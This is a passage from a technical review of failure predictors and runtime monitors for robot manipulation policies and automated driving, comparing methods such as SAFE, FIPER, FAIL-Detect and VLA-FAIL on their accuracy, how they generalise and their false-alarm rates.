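With 500 failure types, perfect repairs cut the failure rate by only 18 per cent, and all the remaining failures are of types that no predictor could have learned from this log. The Good-Turing estimate can be used to tell the two cases apart before any repair, if conditions stay the same.

Koopman argues that automated driving resembles the second case, with a "heavy tail" of events that are each rare but too numerous in total to ignore. In an earlier post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warns that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, recording failures and fixing them. He concludes that cars will also need to detect when they meet something unexpected.

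Attempts to fix a controller's errors sometimes fail, which can keep a predictor trained on its past failures useful for longer. Koopman points to a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that when a single network learns the whole driving task, it may be hard to find the training data that will correct a recurring error. If a known failure persists through several rounds of retraining, a predictor can still learn to warn of it from the records of past failures.

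## Tests on tasks and conditions absent from the training failures

A monitor trained on past failures is not guaranteed to work in new conditions, so researchers have to test it there. Three groups did this with robot arms. One gave a failure predictor tasks it had not trained on, another altered the camera images, and the third improved the policy without changing the monitor.

### New tasks

A VLA accepts almost any written instruction, so engineers cannot collect failures for every task it may receive. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained one predictor on several tasks and tested it on others. They expected this to work because a policy's internal activations can be similar when it fails at different tasks. When they plotted the activations of π₀-FAST, a variant of π₀, the failed runs of different tasks fell in one region, which they call the "failure zone". In most of these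 failures, the actions became unstable and the arm moved into odd positions outside the camera's view. This kind of failure depends little on which object the robot is handling.

At each step *t*, the predictor takes a vector *e*ₜ of activations from the VLA's last layer. The only label is whether the whole run failed (*y* = 1) or succeeded (*y* = 0). Gu and colleagues built two versions. In SAFE-MLP, a small network gives each step a value *p*ₜ between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total *s*ₜ = *p*₁ + … + *p*ₜ. The training loss for one run is

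*L* = *y* Σₜ (*t* − *s*ₜ) + (1 − *y*) Σₜ *s*ₜ.

The total after *t* steps is at most *t*. Training pushes the total towards this maximum for failed runs and towards zero for successful ones. For example, a four-step run with values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 has totals of 0.1, 0.3, 1.2 and 2.1. Its loss is 6.3 if the run failed and 3.7 if it succeeded.

This loss weights early steps most heavily, because each step's value is included in every later total. In a run of 100 steps, the first value counts 100 times and the last only once. That seems a poor match for failed runs, where the early steps are the most likely to have gone well.

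SAFE-LSTM is an LSTM, like Kuhn's predictors for cars, and its score *s*ₜ is always between 0 and 1. Like Rahman and colleagues' probe, it is trained with a binary cross-entropy loss, here summed over the steps of the run with *y* as the label for every step. Both versions have only one or two layers and typically train in less than a minute.

Gu and colleagues used 50 runs of each of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks for each of three policies. They set aside three tasks at random and trained on 60 per cent of the runs of the other seven, or 210 runs. They tested separately on the remaining 140 runs of those seven seen tasks and on all 150 runs of the three unseen tasks. They repeated this with three random splits. To keep elapsed time from helping the predictions, they scored each task's runs only up to the length of its shortest run.

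A fourth test used SimplerEnv, which simulates scenes from well-known sets of real robot recordings. The researchers trained the predictor on three tasks for each of two robots and tested it on one other task per robot. Their last test used a real Franka arm.

The table gives AUROCs for seen tasks, then unseen tasks. For comparison, it includes a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the reference data spread in each direction. The score is the distance from the activations of successful runs minus the distance from those of failed runs. It resembles a novelty score, but a strict novelty detector would not use data from failed runs.

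| Test | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 → 0.735 | 0.702 → 0.725 | 0.620 → 0.589 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 → 0.804 | 0.930 → 0.845 | 0.936 → 0.838 |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 → 0.733 | 0.770 → 0.711 | 0.771 → 0.743 |
| π₀ reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.895 → 0.848 | 0.889 → 0.801 | 0.884 → 0.528 |
| Average of the four simulated tests | 0.814 → 0.780 | 0.823 → 0.770 | 0.803 → 0.674 |
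| π₀-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.868 → 0.642 | 0.773 → 0.587 | 0.755 → 0.539 |

In simulation, the learned predictors' scores fell by only 0.03 to 0.05 on average, while the Mahalanobis score fell by 0.13. About 70 per cent of the Mahalanobis drop comes from SimplerEnv, where the result for unseen tasks also varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.32. On the three LIBERO-10 tests, the Mahalanobis score fell by 0.05 on average, and the scores of the two versions of SAFE fell by 0.03 and 0.04. Most of the evidence that learned predictors transfer better than the Mahalanobis score therefore comes from tests on two SimplerEnv tasks at a time. The best competing method on unseen tasks, which also uses comparisons with stored successes and failures, averaged 0.739.

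The LIBERO-10 tasks were new only to the failure predictor, because the policies' developers had already fine-tuned the policies on LIBERO. The tasks also resemble each other. *FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested another failure predictor on nine of the ten tasks plus one from a related set, training on seven and holding out three. Two of the held-out tasks were close to training tasks. One was to put two moka pots on a stove, after training on a task with one moka pot and a stove, and the other was to put a pair of food items in a basket, after training with a different pair. The third, placing a book in a desk caddy, had no close relative among the training tasks. Gu and colleagues split the ten LIBERO-10 tasks at random, so the overlap varied between their splits.

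The LIBERO test differs from the situation that motivated SAFE because the policy attempted only familiar tasks. Gu and colleagues cite policies with success rates of 80 to 90 per cent on familiar tasks and 30 to 60 per cent on unfamiliar ones. On the other hand, the researchers chose their settings by performance on the seen test runs, which probably raised the seen scores slightly and made the drop on unseen tasks look larger than it was.

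Some of the score may also reflect how hard a starting scene looks. For π₀-FAST in LIBERO, SAFE-MLP had already flagged 40 per cent of the failures after the first step, when the arm had hardly moved. A warning before the attempt begins can be useful, but it cannot be based on the robot's behaviour.

The tests on the real Franka arm were harder. Gu and colleagues used a version of π₀-FAST trained on a large public set of robot recordings, with no further training for their own tasks. They recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth, and held out three tasks in each of five random splits. SAFE-MLP's AUROC fell from 0.868 on tasks seen in training to 0.642 on the held-out tasks. It still beat the other methods tested, the strongest of which fell from 0.804 to 0.603.

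To see what this drop means for alarms, suppose the scores of failures and successes followed bell curves of the same width, and engineers accepted false alarms in 15 per cent of successful runs. The predictor would then catch about 71 per cent of failures on the seen tasks and about 30 per cent on the unseen ones. In practice the false-alarm rate would probably change too. In three of the five tests, conformal thresholds set on seen tasks gave more false alarms than intended on unseen ones.

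Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had no common form, and plots of the activations showed no clear failure zone. Another possible cause is that every real task had equal numbers of failures and successes, so a predictor could not gain by recognising the harder tasks, as it may have done in LIBERO. This can't be the whole explanation, because SAFE-MLP reached 0.848 on SimplerEnv, where the held-out test for each robot covered a single task and recognising harder tasks could not help either.

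### Altered camera images

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, 20 times each, with ordinary images. They then repeated the 100 episodes with a black rectangle over part of every image, keeping the tasks, simulated objects and rule for success the same. The number of successes fell from 57 to 17.

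At every step, the researchers recorded the activations at one point in a layer of OpenVLA and trained a linear probe on them to predict whether a failure was about to happen. A program set the time of failure at the first drop, the first grasp of a wrong object or the first stretch of 25 steps with almost no progress towards the target. If none of these occurred in a failed episode, it used the time limit. Nobody checked these times by hand. Training counted the 20 steps before the failure as positive examples, but testing counted only the last 15, a mismatch that Mahato and Ren acknowledge.

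The best probe, which read layer 16 of the 32 in OpenVLA's language model, had an AUROC of 0.972 on failed episodes with the black rectangle. Probes on layers 8 and 10 scored 0.952 and 0.801. A comparison score, based on how much OpenVLA's actions varied when the image moved slightly, had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

The 0.972 is the chance that a step just before a failure scores higher than another step from the failed episodes. This is narrower than SAFE's AUROC, which measures how well a score separates failed runs from successful ones. The 0.972 comes only from episodes that failed, but an operator does not know in advance whether an episode will fail.

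The probe was also less precise than its AUROC suggests. Averaged over thresholds, only about 35 per cent of the steps it ranked highest were within 15 steps of a failure, though guessing would give about 3 per cent if failed episodes lasted about 500 steps. Training with a 20-step window and testing with a 15-step one probably lowered the figure a little, because testing counted steps 16 to 20 before a failure as wrong.

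The 0.972 is weak evidence even on this narrower question. The researchers trained and tested the probe on separate runs, but both runs used the same five tasks, stored starting positions and seed, the number that fixes a simulation's random choices. The seed also determined how the program altered each image. The second run could therefore have nearly repeated the first, and the probe may have been tested on close copies of its training data. There were also only 83 failed episodes with the rectangle, and consecutive steps of an episode are very similar, so a probe with many adjustable weights can learn the peculiarities of those episodes without learning anything that applies to new ones.

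Elapsed time may also have helped the probe. If a failed episode has no recorded drop, wrong grasp or stall, the steps labelled positive are the last ones before the time limit. A probe that tracks how far the episode has gone would rank those steps highly without detecting anything wrong.

Mahato and Ren then tested the same probe on images shifted sideways or vertically by varying amounts, as if the camera were shaking, and its AUROC fell to 0.689. They also tried a simpler monitor, which scores activations along the line from the average successful episode to the average failed one and is far less able to memorise particular episodes. It scored 0.654 with the rectangle and 0.635 with the shaking camera. The two monitors scored similarly with the shaking camera, which suggests that much of the probe's advantage on the rectangle came from fitting those particular episodes.

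The shaking-camera result still shows that the probe had learned something beyond the rectangle. But this test also reused the tasks, starting positions and seed. The two alterations are also partly alike, because the program fills the strip left by a shifted image with black. Mahato and Ren say the probe may respond to poor image quality in general, or to progress through the task.

A third alteration changed the colour balance and produced no failures in 100 episodes, so there was nothing to detect. This result is strange because OpenVLA had failed in 43 of 100 episodes with ordinary images.

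The researchers also set an alarm threshold at the score that 95 per cent of steps stayed below in a run with ordinary images. A warning began when two steps in a row exceeded this threshold. It lasted three steps, during which the arm received a command to do nothing. The best probe gave 3.32 warnings per episode, which would be a nuisance to anyone supervising the robot.

Not all of these warnings are false alarms, because "clean" episodes are simply those with unaltered images, and many may have failed, as 43 per cent did in the main test. The threshold also makes frequent warnings almost inevitable, because 5 per cent of steps exceed it however good the score is. The reported figures imply episodes of about 380 steps, so that is about 19 steps per episode. A stricter threshold would have given fewer warnings, but Mahato and Ren do not report how many failures the probe would then have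 caught.

### A better policy with the same judge

In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the policy and kept the monitor fixed. Their monitor, which they call a judge, is Qwen3.8-27B, a general vision-language model that was not trained on this robot's failures. After each attempt, it receives the final camera image and a question asking whether the robot carried out its instruction. The attempt passes if the model gives "yes" a probability of at least a half. The judge is not strictly a failure predictor because it cannot warn of a failure in advance, but like a frozen predictor it stays the same while the policy improves.

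In the simulated task, an arm places a 4-centimetre cube in a tray whose rim is 2 centimetres above its floor. The policy is a script with a few random settings, such as where to lower the cube, how far to lower it and whether to let go. In each round, the script made 100 attempts in new scenes. The researchers kept the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes and fitted the random settings to them for the next round. The judge assessed every attempt, but its answers did not affect training.

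Guan and colleagues focused on "hovers", attempts that end with the arm still holding the cube more than 6 millimetres above the tray floor. They repeated the experiment with 20 seeds and counted five rounds per seed, giving 10,000 attempts per column of the table. They also fitted the settings to all attempts, including failures, to separate the effects of refitting from those of keeping only successes.

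| Share | No training | Fitted to all attempts | Fitted to successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers the judge misses | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that end in an undetected hover | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Hovers with the cube below the rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

Training on successes made the robot much better, but it raised the judge's miss rate on the remaining hovers by 18.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval 9.7 to 28.1).

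The tray's rim explains most of this. The camera views the tray from the front at a low angle. When the arm holds the cube above the rim, the gap beneath the cube is visible, but when the arm holds it lower, the rim hides the gap and the cube appears to be resting in the tray. To test this, the researchers had the arm hold the cube at two low and two high heights in each of 40 scenes, with two sideways positions per height, for a total of 160 low and 160 high hovers. The judge passed 148 of the low hovers and none of the high ones. With a camera directly above the tray, it passed none of the low hovers. With an oblique camera, it passed all of the low hovers and 85 of the high ones.

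An ordinary test before training would have missed the problem. On an earlier set of front-camera images, the judge made no errors, passing all 51 successful placements and none of the 32 hovers, but all of those hovers were above the rim.

The judge's miss rate for each kind of hover hardly changed. Without training, the judge missed 431 of 499 low hovers (86 per cent) and 66 of 1,093 high ones (6 per cent). After training on successes, it missed 82 of 91 (90 per cent) and 4 of 84 (5 per cent). If these rates had stayed at 86 and 6 per cent and only the mix of hovers had changed, the overall miss rate would have risen from 31 to about 48 per cent, close to the actual 49 per cent. The experiment measured the effect of residual failures that the sum over failure types predicts.

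Training lowered the remaining hovers because the script uses the same height setting whether it lets go of the cube or keeps hold of it. Low releases succeed more often, so fitting to successes lowers the height for both, even though the training data never include a hover. The script also caps the probability of letting go at 98 per cent, and training reached that cap in every round. The remaining hovers therefore come largely from a limit that the researchers built in. Without it, training might have removed nearly all of them.

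Fitting to all attempts, successful or not, raised the miss rate by 10.3 points, and keeping only the successes added another 8.6. More than half of the total increase therefore did not depend on the robot learning to succeed. The researchers link part of the first increase to the mathematical form of the height setting, which changed after the first round and favoured lower positions.

Both miss figures are needed because they support different decisions. Let *b* be the share of attempts that end in a hover and *c* the share of hovers that the judge misses. The share of attempts that end in an undetected hover is

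*m* = *bc*.

Here *b* fell by a factor of nine and *c* rose by a factor of 1.6, so *m* fell to about a sixth of its old value. The trained policy is much better for someone harmed by each unnoticed mistake. But *m* is a poor measure of whether the judge still works, and engineers who rely on the judge to find the remaining failures need *c* instead.

Counting the hovers the judge rejects and correcting for its old miss rate of 31 per cent would underestimate the number of hovers. After training, the judge rejected 89, which gives an estimate of about 129, but the true number was 175. Quoting only the rise in *c* would also mislead, because it could make a greatly improved robot sound more dangerous.

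Guan and colleagues showed this effect for one judge, one task and one camera, with a simple script in simulation. They designed the final version of the experiment after seeing earlier results and reused some seed numbers, so they don't treat it as independent confirmation. A small trial with a neural-network policy could not test the mechanism, because only 3 of its 500 attempts ended in a hover. The miss rates cover only hovers, which made up a little over half of the failures left after training.

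A predictor trained on this robot's failures might have done better. The untrained policy produced 499 low hovers in 10,000 attempts, enough to learn from if the input distinguishes them from other attempts. The front camera image often doesn't, but the gripper's position does, because the gripper stays closed around the cube in every hover.

### Comparing the three kinds of change

The policy stays the same when the task changes, so its activations can keep the same meaning. A predictor can then detect a familiar kind of failure, such as the arm freezing, in a task that was absent from its training data. This worked fairly well in simulation, where a policy's failures had much in common, but poorly on the real arm, where they did not.

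Altering the image changes the activations directly, whether or not the policy fails. A useful test therefore needs both failures and successes under an alteration that the predictor was not trained on, from starting positions that it was not trained on either. Mahato and Ren used a new alteration but not new starting positions, so their result of 0.689 probably overestimates performance in episodes where both are new.

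Improving the policy changes which failures are left. Guan and colleagues could isolate this effect because their judge uses only images, and a hover looks the same whichever policy caused it. Retraining also changes the policy's activations, which is a second problem for predictors that read them. When Jadhav and colleagues switched tasks or policy versions in recordings of real robots, a frozen predictor's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.536. Each task had its own fine-tuned policy, so the drop could come from the new task, the new activations or both.

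The three losses are also measured differently, so their sizes do not show which change is the most harmful. AUROC summarises the ranking of all failures together, so it can stay high even if the predictor misses one rare kind. If 95 per cent of failures are easy to detect and the other 5 per cent look exactly like successes, the AUROC could still be about 0.975. Once engineers had fixed the easy failures, the same predictor would do no better than chance on the rest.

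## Detecting trouble without any failure examples

Failures that remain after repairs may not resemble any in the log, so some researchers build monitors without failure records. Some of these monitors learn what successful runs look like and raise an alarm when a run differs. Others raise an alarm when the controller's successive plans disagree. This approach suits robot policies that learn by imitating people, because the demonstrators nearly always complete the task and engineers start with many successes and few if any failures.

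A complete list of failures would also be hard to write. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, a single policy for putting a square nut on a peg sometimes missed the nut, dropped it early or late, or left it tilted on the peg at various angles.

### FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues' monitor, FAIL-Detect, works in two stages. The first computes a single score from the latest camera images and robot state, and some versions of the score also use the planned actions. The second sets an upper limit on the score for each moment of a run. The researchers compared nine scores, and the most consistent was one of their own, logpZO.

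Let *O* be the list of numbers that describes the current observation, and let *Z* be a list of random numbers of the same length, drawn from a standard bell curve. During training, a network *f* receives points on the straight line from *O* to *Z* and learns the direction between them, *Z* − *O*. For a new observation, the monitor takes one step from the starting end of the line:

*Ẑ* = *O* + *f*(*O*, 0), with score ‖*Ẑ*‖².

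Xu and colleagues reason that a familiar observation should map to ordinary random numbers and an unfamiliar one to values far outside their usual range. With a single step, the score may work for a simpler reason. At the start of the line, the input contains no information about *Z*, so the best prediction uses the average *Z*, which is zero. For familiar observations, *f*(*O*, 0) should therefore be close to −*O* and the score close to zero. The score then measures how badly the network predicts on inputs unlike its training data.

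The second stage uses a threshold that changes during each run, much like Hide-and-Seek's. The researchers set it so that about 95 per cent of successful runs in familiar conditions stay below it throughout. They used 898 successful runs for the nut task in simulation but only 17 to 30 for each test on real robots.

The simulated tests covered four tasks, each with the camera in its usual position and with the camera raised by 10 centimetres partway through. Choosing the best score in each test gives a balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots. An engineer has to choose the score in advance, so they would probably do a little worse.

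logpZO ranked first in nine or ten of 16 simulated comparisons (the paper gives both counts). Half of these used a "weighted accuracy", where it did especially well. This measure weights the share of failures caught by the policy's success rate. On a task that the policy completes 98 per cent of the time, a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 0.98. Balanced accuracy, which gives such a monitor 0.5, was kinder to a rival score, random network distillation.

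In tests on real robots, the approach sometimes went wrong when conditions changed. In one test, two arms had to wipe up a spill with a green towel, although the training data had contained only white and grey ones. One of the policies still succeeded in 76 per cent of 50 attempts. But with thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most of the scores did worse in the altered tests, and some flagged nearly every successful run.

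Xu and colleagues propose setting new thresholds from successful runs in the altered conditions, but this requires some successes there first. They also argue that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps ought to count as failures. That may be reasonable for a robot near people, but it changes the definition of failure to suit the monitor.

### Requiring two warning signs

FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, is designed to ignore harmless novelty by flagging trouble only when it detects both a run of unfamiliar observations and continued uncertainty in the policy's planned actions.

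To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER uses random network distillation. Engineers create a network *g* with random weights and never train it. They then train a second network *f* to copy its outputs on observations from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs:

*s*(*O*) = ‖*f*(*O*) − *g*(*O*)‖.

If *g* outputs (0.40, −0.20) for a familiar image and *f* outputs (0.41, −0.19), the score is 0.014. For an image unlike the training data, *g* might output (0.9, 0.1) and *f* (0.5, 0.4), for a score of 0.5. The outputs of *g* are arbitrary and serve only as targets that *f* can learn to reproduce well near its training data. Both networks receive the image features that the policy uses, so a change in the image that does not affect these features should not raise the score.

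Action-chunk entropy measures the uncertainty. The policy generates a batch of possible plans for the same moment. For each future step, the monitor divides space into cells, counts the share *p*_c of plans that put the gripper in cell *c*, and calculates

*E* = −Σ_c *p*_c log₂ *p*_c.

It then adds up *E* over the steps of the plan. At a given step, *E* is 0 if all eight plans in a batch put the gripper in the same cell, 1 if four put it in one cell to the left of an obstacle and four in one cell to the right, and 3 if they put it in eight different cells. The spread of positions would be a worse measure, because it would be large for two tight groups on either side of an obstacle even though both routes may be good.

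FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. The tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair into place. Each simulated task had 50 successful runs and each real one had 10, used both to train the networks and to set the thresholds. The test runs included altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size. Detection time in the table is when the alarm came, as a share of the longest possible run, averaged over the failures caught.

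| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER (both signs) | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Action-chunk entropy alone | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Random network distillation alone | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The developers chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results on these same five tasks, so the figures are probably somewhat high. As with ActProbe, detection time does not measure how long before a failure the method raises an alarm.

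FIPER, which requires two signs before it raises an alarm, caught 91 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 35 per cent of successful runs. With the same thresholds but only one sign required, it caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95 per cent of successful runs.

Even a false alarm rate of 35 per cent is far above the 1 to 10 per cent that the developers aimed for. They prove a limit on false alarms for runs under familiar conditions, but it does not cover the sensitive threshold used for the table. With a stricter threshold that the limit does cover, FIPER caught 72 per cent of failures with 16 per cent false alarms. Balanced accuracy was again 0.78, but the average alarm came 47 per cent of the way through the run.

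### Checking whether the plans agree

Like ActProbe, Sentinel, the monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, compares the steps that successive plans share. It uses STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), which samples many plans at each decision and measures how far their distribution over the shared steps has moved from that of the previous batch. STAC adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a fixed threshold.

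A running total tends to grow with time, so STAC can end up flagging long runs rather than failing ones. On the nut task with the usual camera, its average alarm came at step 352, although successful runs took only 151 steps on average. When Xu and colleagues used a threshold that changed during the run, the average alarm came at step 119. The FIPER paper also concluded that running totals recognise failed runs mainly by their length. In its tests, STAC had a balanced accuracy of 0.68 and a detection time of 0.42. STAC was also slow. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it took 1.45 seconds per step with 256 sampled plans, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

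*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) checks consistency using only the plans that the robot would generate anyway. For each direction of gripper movement, it divides the average gap between the old and new plans over their shared steps by the distance the new plan covers in those steps. Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres and the new one at 11, 14 and 17. The average gap is 2 centimetres and the new plan covers 6, so the score is 0.33. The division makes a 2-centimetre disagreement count for more during slow, precise work. The monitor keeps a running average that gives each new value a weight of 10 per cent, so a single change of plan has little effect.

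VLA-FAIL adds a novelty score based on the policy's activations. The activations depend partly on the random numbers from which the policy generates its actions, so the monitor uses the same random numbers each time. For each planned action, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance between the activations and those from the training data, then keeps the largest distance. A feature that usually varies by about 0.1 and is now 0.3 from its average adds 9 to the squared distance if it varies independently of the others.

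Unlike FIPER, VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score is too high, because the two scores tend to catch different failures. The consistency score did well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements. The distance score was better when the policy kept repeating a failed action or fell back on movements that did not fit the scene.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs, X-VLA and π₀.₅, on six real tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the LIBERO tasks in many ways. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the share of runs that fail for a random one, so figures for different policies are not directly comparable. These are the averages on LIBERO-Plus.

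| Score | X-VLA | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Plan consistency alone | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Activation distance alone | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| VLA-FAIL (either) | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The combination was slightly worse than plan consistency alone on this measure. It gave earlier alarms for X-VLA at comparable precision, but not for π₀.₅. In a real kitchen task with π₀.₅, plan consistency scored 0.99, the distance 0.62 and the combination 0.74, so adding a weak score to a strong one can make detection worse when either can raise the alarm.

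VLA-FAIL's main practical advantage is speed, since it added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each decision. Seligmann and colleagues found the methods that sample many plans too slow to run live. They also admit that their monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops too soon or ignores its instruction, because such a robot may produce familiar activations and consistent plans.

### Filtering out harmless surprises

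*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a monitor in which a statistical detector first looks for anything unusual and a vision-language model then judges whether it matters. The second step is needed because something unusual, such as a person walking past in the background, may be no threat to the task.

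The detector divides each image from the demonstrations into patches and stores the average and spread of each patch's features at each moment of the task. During a run, it uses optimal transport to match the current image's patches to the stored ones with the smallest total difference. It compares the image with every stored moment and keeps the closest match, so a robot that works more slowly than the demonstrator won't necessarily look abnormal. Each patch has its own threshold, and an image counts as unusual when enough patches exceed theirs.

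The vision-language model, Qwen2.5-7B, only then receives the current image, the matching demonstration image, a task description and a heat map of the unusual areas. Its output determines whether the robot may continue.

Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on recordings of a soldering task and on BotFails, their own dataset of ten household and industrial tasks. For soldering, the share of images the detector correctly passed fell by 23 percentage points when harmless surprises had to be passed too. The filter recovered much of this loss. With it, FIDeL caught 85.8 per cent of the images that showed a failure and correctly passed 74.8 per cent of the rest, but the filter also dismissed a few real failures.

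This kind of filter can only remove alarms. If the detector classifies a failure as normal, the vision-language model never receives the image. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a robot that must press buttons in a particular order. Even if it presses them in the wrong order, each image matches some moment in the demonstrations.

### Asking a vision-language model directly

Engineers can also drop the detector and ask a general vision-language model whether the robot is failing. Such a model needs no failure examples from this robot, and it can use the written instruction to detect that the robot has picked up the wrong object. Sentinel uses such a model alongside STAC to catch robots that move smoothly but make no progress.

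These models vary widely in how well they judge robots. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gave 13 models recordings of 2,197 completed attempts from 14 public sources and asked whether each had succeeded. About three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest were staged or made by editing recordings. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it was wrong roughly one time in four. The test left out the largest general-purpose models, which might do better.

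The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, with a best score of 0.95 on one source. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated, no model exceeded 0.60. The models also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear, much like the judge in the tray-placement study. Part of the problem was that the decisive area takes up only a few dozen pixels. When Gemini 3 Flash chose a region and then judged a cropped image, its average rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

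Five of the models tested on FailBench had been specially trained to detect robot failures, and they scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Wherever Navasardyan and colleagues could compare such a model with the general model it came from, the specially trained one did worse. These models seem to have learned patterns from one collection of failures that did not hold elsewhere. The result may not apply to small failure predictors that read a policy's activations, because they are a different kind of model.

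FailBench's models judged recordings of completed attempts, which is easier in one respect than giving an early warning because the recordings include the outcome. A live monitor has less evidence and little time. Pairing the model with a faster check helps with speed, but the pair can still miss failures. In Rolland and colleagues' comparison, Sentinel tended to classify runs as normal, and they suspect it missed failures visible only in the images.

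### Novelty detection or learned failure prediction

Monitors that learn only from successes do not depend on which failures a log contains, and they get more training data as the policy improves. Monitors that use the policy's internal features, such as FIPER and VLA-FAIL, still need refitting when the policy changes.

These methods appear safe in unfamiliar conditions because they treat such conditions as dangerous. As the snow example showed, the old records cannot confirm that they are, and with the green towel they often weren't.

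In familiar scenes, monitors trained without failure examples can miss failures that a predictor trained on failures may recognise, such as a cube held just above a tray.

*Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) reports the same division for software that predicts the movements of road users. A density score, which measures how common a scene's features were in the training data, was good at detecting novel driving scenes. A network trained on the software's past errors was better at predicting the size of the error. SAFE, which learns from failures, also did better than the Mahalanobis score on unseen robot tasks, but mainly in one simulator.

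Combining a learned failure predictor's score with a novelty detector's helps when the two catch different failures. Suppose a controller fails in 100 of 900 familiar situations and 40 of 100 novel ones. The learned predictor catches 80 per cent of the familiar failures and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of the familiar successes. In novel situations it raises alarms at random, 10 per cent of the time. The novelty detector raises an alarm in every novel situation and in no familiar one.

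| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor alone | 84 of 140 | 86 of 860 |
| Novelty detector alone | 40 of 140 | 60 of 860 |
| Alarm if either does | 120 of 140 | 140 of 860 |
| Alarm only if both do | 4 of 140 | 6 of 860 |

Requiring both scores to agree doesn't work here because they respond to different failures. It worked for FIPER because most failures in its tests triggered both of its warning signs. Accepting an alarm from either score is the better rule in this example, though it produces more false alarms.

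The number of extra false alarms depends on how well the controller handles novel situations. If it failed in only 10 of the 100 novel situations, adding the novelty detector would catch 9 more failures and raise 81 more false alarms. The extra alarms might still be worthwhile for a car that can slow down slightly each time, but probably not for a warehouse robot that must stop and wait for a person.

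## Creating failures on purpose and learning from new ones after deployment

A novelty detector can flag an unfamiliar scene, but its score doesn't show whether the controller will fail there. To find out, engineers need data from the controller's attempts in that scene or a similar one. They can collect this data before deployment by searching a simulator for failures or altering the robot's surroundings. They can also keep training the predictor on the robot's successes and failures after deployment.

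### Searching a simulator for rare failures

Random simulation is a slow way to find the failures of a controller that seldom fails. If each run fails with probability *p*, estimating *p* to within a relative error ε takes about

*N* = (1 − *p*) / (*p*ε²)

runs. For a failure in one run out of 10,000 and an error of 10 per cent, that is about a million runs, of which only about 100 fail.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the study of the driver-assistance program OpenPilot, approached the failures in steps instead. The researchers scored each run by *f*, the shortest time to collision, and chose a series of falling limits *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, ending at the failure threshold γ of 0.1 seconds. The probability of failure is then a product of much larger probabilities:

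*P*(*f* < γ) = *P*(*f* < *L*₁) × *P*(*f* < *L*₂ | *f* < *L*₁) × … × *P*(*f* < γ | *f* < *L*₍K−1₎).

Adaptive multilevel splitting generates increasingly dangerous runs in rounds. Suppose testers start with 1,000 random runs, and in half of them the time to collision falls below four seconds. They replace the safer 500 with copies of the more dangerous ones. They then change each copy slightly, for example by moving the sun or another car's starting point, and accept only changes that keep the time to collision below four seconds. A sampling rule also keeps the copies in the proportions that ordinary traffic would produce. The next round repeats this with a lower limit, perhaps three seconds. Each round halves the share of ordinary traffic that the runs represent, so after 13 rounds they represent about one run in 8,000.

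In the experiment, OpenPilot drove with five other cars on a kilometre of simulated highway for up to ten seconds. Each run was defined by 426 numbers: four for the weather, 18 for the cars' starting positions and speeds, and 404 weights in a neural network that drove the other cars in imitation of people. The estimated failure rate was about one in 10,000 runs, or one in about 1,250 miles at roughly 200 metres per run. For events this rare, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate up to tenfold compared with the same number of random runs. For milder events, with a time to collision above 0.8 seconds, random simulation was more efficient.

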